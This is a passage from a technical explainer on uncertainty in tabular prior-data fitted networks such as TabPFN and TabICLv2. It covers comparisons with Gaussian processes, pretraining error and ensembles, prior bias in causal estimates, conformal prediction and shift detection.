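| Buckling | 40 | 1.567 (0.044 + 1.523) | 0.656 (0.655 + 0.001) |
| Buckling | 160 | 0.056 (0.025 + 0.031) | 0.155 (0.153 + 0.002) |
| Griewank, 10 inputs | 100 | 0.111 (0.111 + 0.000) | 2.460 (2.270 + 0.190) |
| Rosenbrock, 10 inputs | 400 | 1.588 (1.194 + 0.394) | 0.500 (0.467 + 0.033) |
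| Elevators (real) | 720 | 1.685 (1.245 + 0.413) | 1.327 (1.029 + 0.297) |
| Pumadyn (real) | 1,280 | 0.950 (0.865 + 0.085) | 1.137 (0.907 + 0.231) |

Neither method was better overall. The Gaussian process did far better than TabPFN when its kernel suited the function, as with Griewank, but extra data helped TabPFN much more than the Gaussian process when the kernel was a poor fit, as with Rosenbrock.

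On the buckling problem with 40 training points, the Gaussian process had a smaller typical error than TabPFN (0.174 compared with 0.419), but its intervals were only 0.044 wide and often missed the true value. This is probably because its predictions relied on a single best kernel setting, estimated from very little data, and ignored the uncertainty in that setting. TabPFN's intervals were about 15 times as wide and almost never missed. With 160 points, the Gaussian process had better accuracy and a better interval score, and TabPFN's intervals were still wider than necessary.

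A Gaussian process is also easier for a user to fix than TabPFN. Switching to a more flexible kernel greatly improved its results on Rosenbrock and on another function where it had stopped improving with more data. Changing TabPFN's settings made no meaningful difference. However, with 40 inputs and 1,600 training points, fitting a Gaussian process took 8 to 15 minutes on a CPU, while TabPFN took 5 seconds on a GPU.

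These results cover only a few problems and a version of TabPFN that Prior Labs has since replaced. The interval score also combines accuracy with calibration, so a better score does not by itself mean better coverage.

### Uncertainty left by pretraining

A network's predictions can be unreliable even for tasks that its prior covers, because training only approximates the exact Bayesian answer. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, separate three sources of error in a PFN:

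- Context error is the loss that even exact Bayesian prediction suffers because the context does not fully identify the task.
- Prior error arises because real tasks differ from the synthetic training tasks.
- Amortisation error is the difference between the network's predictions and the exact Bayesian predictions for its prior.

Pretraining directly reduces only the amortisation error. Researchers measured this error by training PFNs on a prior simple enough for a long Markov chain Monte Carlo run to approximate the exact answer. On average, the PFNs' predictions were very close to that answer. The remaining error was concentrated in a few inputs near the boundary between classes. With 1,024 or more context points, 10% of the inputs accounted for over 80% of the error.

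The PFNs were well calibrated on average despite this error. Multiplying all the inputs by 1.5, 2 or 3 widened the gap to the exact Bayesian prediction. That prediction was still the right target, because the prior over functions had not changed, but the networks approximated it less well for inputs that were rare in training.

Nobody can compute the exact answer for realistic priors, so Hülskamp and colleagues trained several networks independently and measured how much they disagreed. For small versions of TabICLv2, the loss due to limited training data fell roughly in proportion to the number of synthetic datasets, but disagreement levelled off. Beyond about 10,000 datasets, the share of predicted labels on which two networks differed fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. For another small model, this share fell from 6.7% to 3.7%. Increasing TabICLv2 from 1.5 to 9 million parameters reduced disagreement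 on real data from 7.5% to 5.9%.

Averaging the networks' predictions, as a deep ensemble does, removes part of this error. As with averaging over the orders of a prompt, the expected log loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the networks' average loss, whatever the task. For example, if two networks assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 to the correct label, the log loss of the averaged prediction is 0.043 nats lower than their average loss.

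Ensembling gave a small but consistent gain. An ensemble of eight full-size TabICLv2 networks did better than its average member on all 51 datasets in one benchmark. On 170 other classification datasets, it reduced log loss from 0.3621 to 0.3592. An ensemble of four gave about 85% of the gain. Sampling variations of each network's weights added little.

*On the Uncertainty in Prior-Data Fitted Network Pretraining* (ICML 2026) also reports that larger models and longer pretraining do not remove all of this uncertainty. Longer training may still be a good alternative to an ensemble. The paper's ensemble had eight networks, each trained for only 27.5% as many steps as the official TabICLv2. The ensemble took about three times as much computation to train as the official model and eight times as much to run. Its benchmark rating was slightly lower, at 1552 compared with 1575, though the difference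 was within the margin of error. Its main advantage was that the eight networks could train in parallel, which took about a third of the time.

An ensemble cannot remove errors that all its members share. If every network had trained on smooth functions, they would all predict about 0.965 for the periodic function at $x=1.5$, and their agreement would be misleading. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is right. High disagreement is still a useful warning, because disagreement tends to rise on unfamiliar data. Its median was 0.0011 nats on 30 datasets within the prior's range and 0.0043 nats on 38 datasets that were larger, had more features or classes, or had test rows from a different time or group.

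Martingale posteriors measure the uncertainty that remains for one fixed network because its context is limited. Nagler and Rügamer point out that their version needs only an existing pretrained model, whereas an ensemble requires training several. But a method that uses only one network cannot show how much the answer would change with another training run.

### When the prior distorts a causal estimate

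A prior can also strongly affect an estimate even when there is a lot of data. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh et al., 2026) studies this problem for the average treatment effect, the average difference that a treatment makes to an outcome. If doctors give radiotherapy mainly to sicker patients, comparing treated and untreated patients understates its benefit. An analyst can correct for this distortion, called confounding, if the data record everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

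In 512 synthetic datasets generated from the priors of several PFNs, the true treatment effect was usually close to the simple difference between groups. These priors therefore strongly favor little confounding, which can bias the PFNs' estimates when confounding is large.

With more data, the bias may shrink more slowly than the interval around the estimate. Suppose the bias is half a standard error with 100 patients and shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, while the standard error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. The coverage of a 95% interval then falls from 92% with 100 patients to 65% with 10,000, and to almost zero with a million.

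Melnychuk and colleagues want PFNs to have frequentist consistency, meaning that the posterior for the effect approaches the distribution of an efficient classical estimator as the sample grows. Under the conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, this happens whatever the prior, and 95% intervals contain the true effect close to 95% of the time in large samples.

Their correction uses a second model to predict who receives the treatment. Let $A$ be 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one, and let $Y$ be the outcome and $X$ the patient's characteristics. The predicted outcomes with and without treatment are $\mu_1(X)$ and $\mu_0(X)$, and the predicted probability of treatment is $\pi(X)$. Each patient contributes

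$$\mu_1(X)-\mu_0(X)+\frac{A-\pi(X)}{\pi(X)\,(1-\pi(X))}\big(Y-\mu_A(X)\big).$$

The first part is the predicted effect, and the second corrects it using the patient's actual outcome. If a treated patient had a 25% chance of treatment, the fraction equals 4, so an outcome 0.5 above the prediction adds 2 to that patient's contribution. The method averages these contributions with random weights and repeats the calculation for many plausible versions of $\mu$ and $\pi$, drawn from martingale posteriors built on TabPFN.

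The correction works in theory if the product of the errors in $\mu$ and $\pi$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, even if neither error does so by itself. In tests on synthetic data, TabPFN's product shrank fast enough up to about 5,000 training rows but not beyond, because TabPFN estimated treatment probabilities near 0 and 1 poorly. The paper therefore recommends current PFNs mainly for medium-sized datasets.

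They also tested the correction on 77 partly simulated datasets with 4,802 rows each. Among four TabPFN-based methods, one of the two corrected versions came closest to the classical distribution in 71% of runs, and an uncorrected version did in the other 29%. A corrected version was best calibrated in 57% of cases. The benefit was less clear for CausalPFN, whose training data include each person's outcome both with and without treatment. At one setting, its uncorrected estimate came closest to the classical distribution in 54% of runs. These percentages don't measure how much better the best method was.

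### Broader priors

Training on a wider range of tasks is the most direct remedy. In exact Bayesian prediction, a mixed prior that gives weight $w$ to the right kind of task assigns any data at least $w$ times the probability that the right prior alone would. Its total log loss is therefore at most $\ln(1/w)$ nats higher. For a weight of 1%, the limit is 4.6 nats, however many data points there are. Adding 1% of fair coins to the bag would be enough to correct the prediction after 53 heads and 47 tails.

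The extra loss of 4.6 nats is negligible when spread over 1,000 points, but over five points it is almost 1 nat per point. The limit also does not apply to a trained network that approximates the mixed prior badly. This is a risk for a kind of task that makes up only 1% of the training data, because it has little influence on the average loss. Finally, whoever chooses the training tasks has to think of including the right kind.

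*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares nine models pretrained on real data, synthetic data or data from a mixture of generators. It tests them on three real datasets whose test and training populations differ. Nine models are too few to isolate the effect of the prior, since they also differ in size and design.

### Conformal prediction

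Conformal prediction guarantees coverage without assuming that the prior is right. The most common version sets aside some labelled rows for calibration:

1. Give the model the remaining labelled rows as context.
2. Score how badly each calibration row's true output fits the model's prediction.
3. With 99 calibration rows and a target of 95%, take the 95th-smallest score as the threshold.
4. For a new row, include every output whose score is no higher than the threshold.

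If the new row and the calibration rows are exchangeable, the new row's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is within the threshold at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, although the sets will then be larger.

Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, applied this method to TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2. Each prediction set contains the outputs with the highest predicted density, so it can have gaps when the predicted distribution has several peaks. On one test function with skewed noise, a set needed to contain about 96.8% of TabPFN's predicted probability to cover the true output 95% of the time. Calibration improved average coverage for both models. Setting aside more rows for calibration sometimes improved coverage further, even though this left the model with less context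 and made its predictions less accurate.

The 95% coverage guarantee holds on average over inputs and possible calibration sets. If 90% of patients have 100% coverage and the other 10% have 50%, the average is still 95%. Even when coverage is the same for every input, coverage with a particular set of 99 calibration rows typically differs from 95% by about 2 percentage points.

Few-shot tasks often have too little data for this method. With fewer than 19 calibration rows, a guaranteed 95% set has to include every possible output. Full conformal prediction doesn't set any rows aside. It adds the new row to the context with each candidate output in turn and checks how well that row fits compared with the real examples. This usually requires retraining the model for every candidate, but *From predictions to confidence intervals* (2025) uses a transformer's in-context predictions instead. Full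 conformal prediction still needs at least 19 examples for a useful 95% set. With the chemist's five temperatures, it can guarantee at most 83% without including every possible output.

Full conformal prediction also requires the scores to treat all the points symmetrically. *Optimizing In-Context Learning for Efficient Full Conformal Prediction* (Deng, Park and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a transformer whose predictions do not depend on context order. With a causal mask, the new point's score could depend on its position in the sequence, and the standard guarantee would no longer apply.

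Conformal prediction can correct for a difference between the training tasks and the new task, because the calibration rows come from the new task, but it can't correct for a difference between the calibration rows and the test rows. In the periodic example, if all the calibration rows were also at whole numbers, the model would appear almost perfect, and the calibrated interval at $x=1.5$ would still miss the true value of −1. Calibration rows spread evenly between 0 and 3 would reveal the problem.

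*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proposes a method to detect shifts that make a PFN less accurate. It compares the method with 15 existing warning signals, using TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2 on 14 datasets, with the alarm threshold set to allow 5% false alarms. An alarm can warn users that the intervals may no longer be reliable, but recalibrating them still requires new labelled data from the changed conditions.
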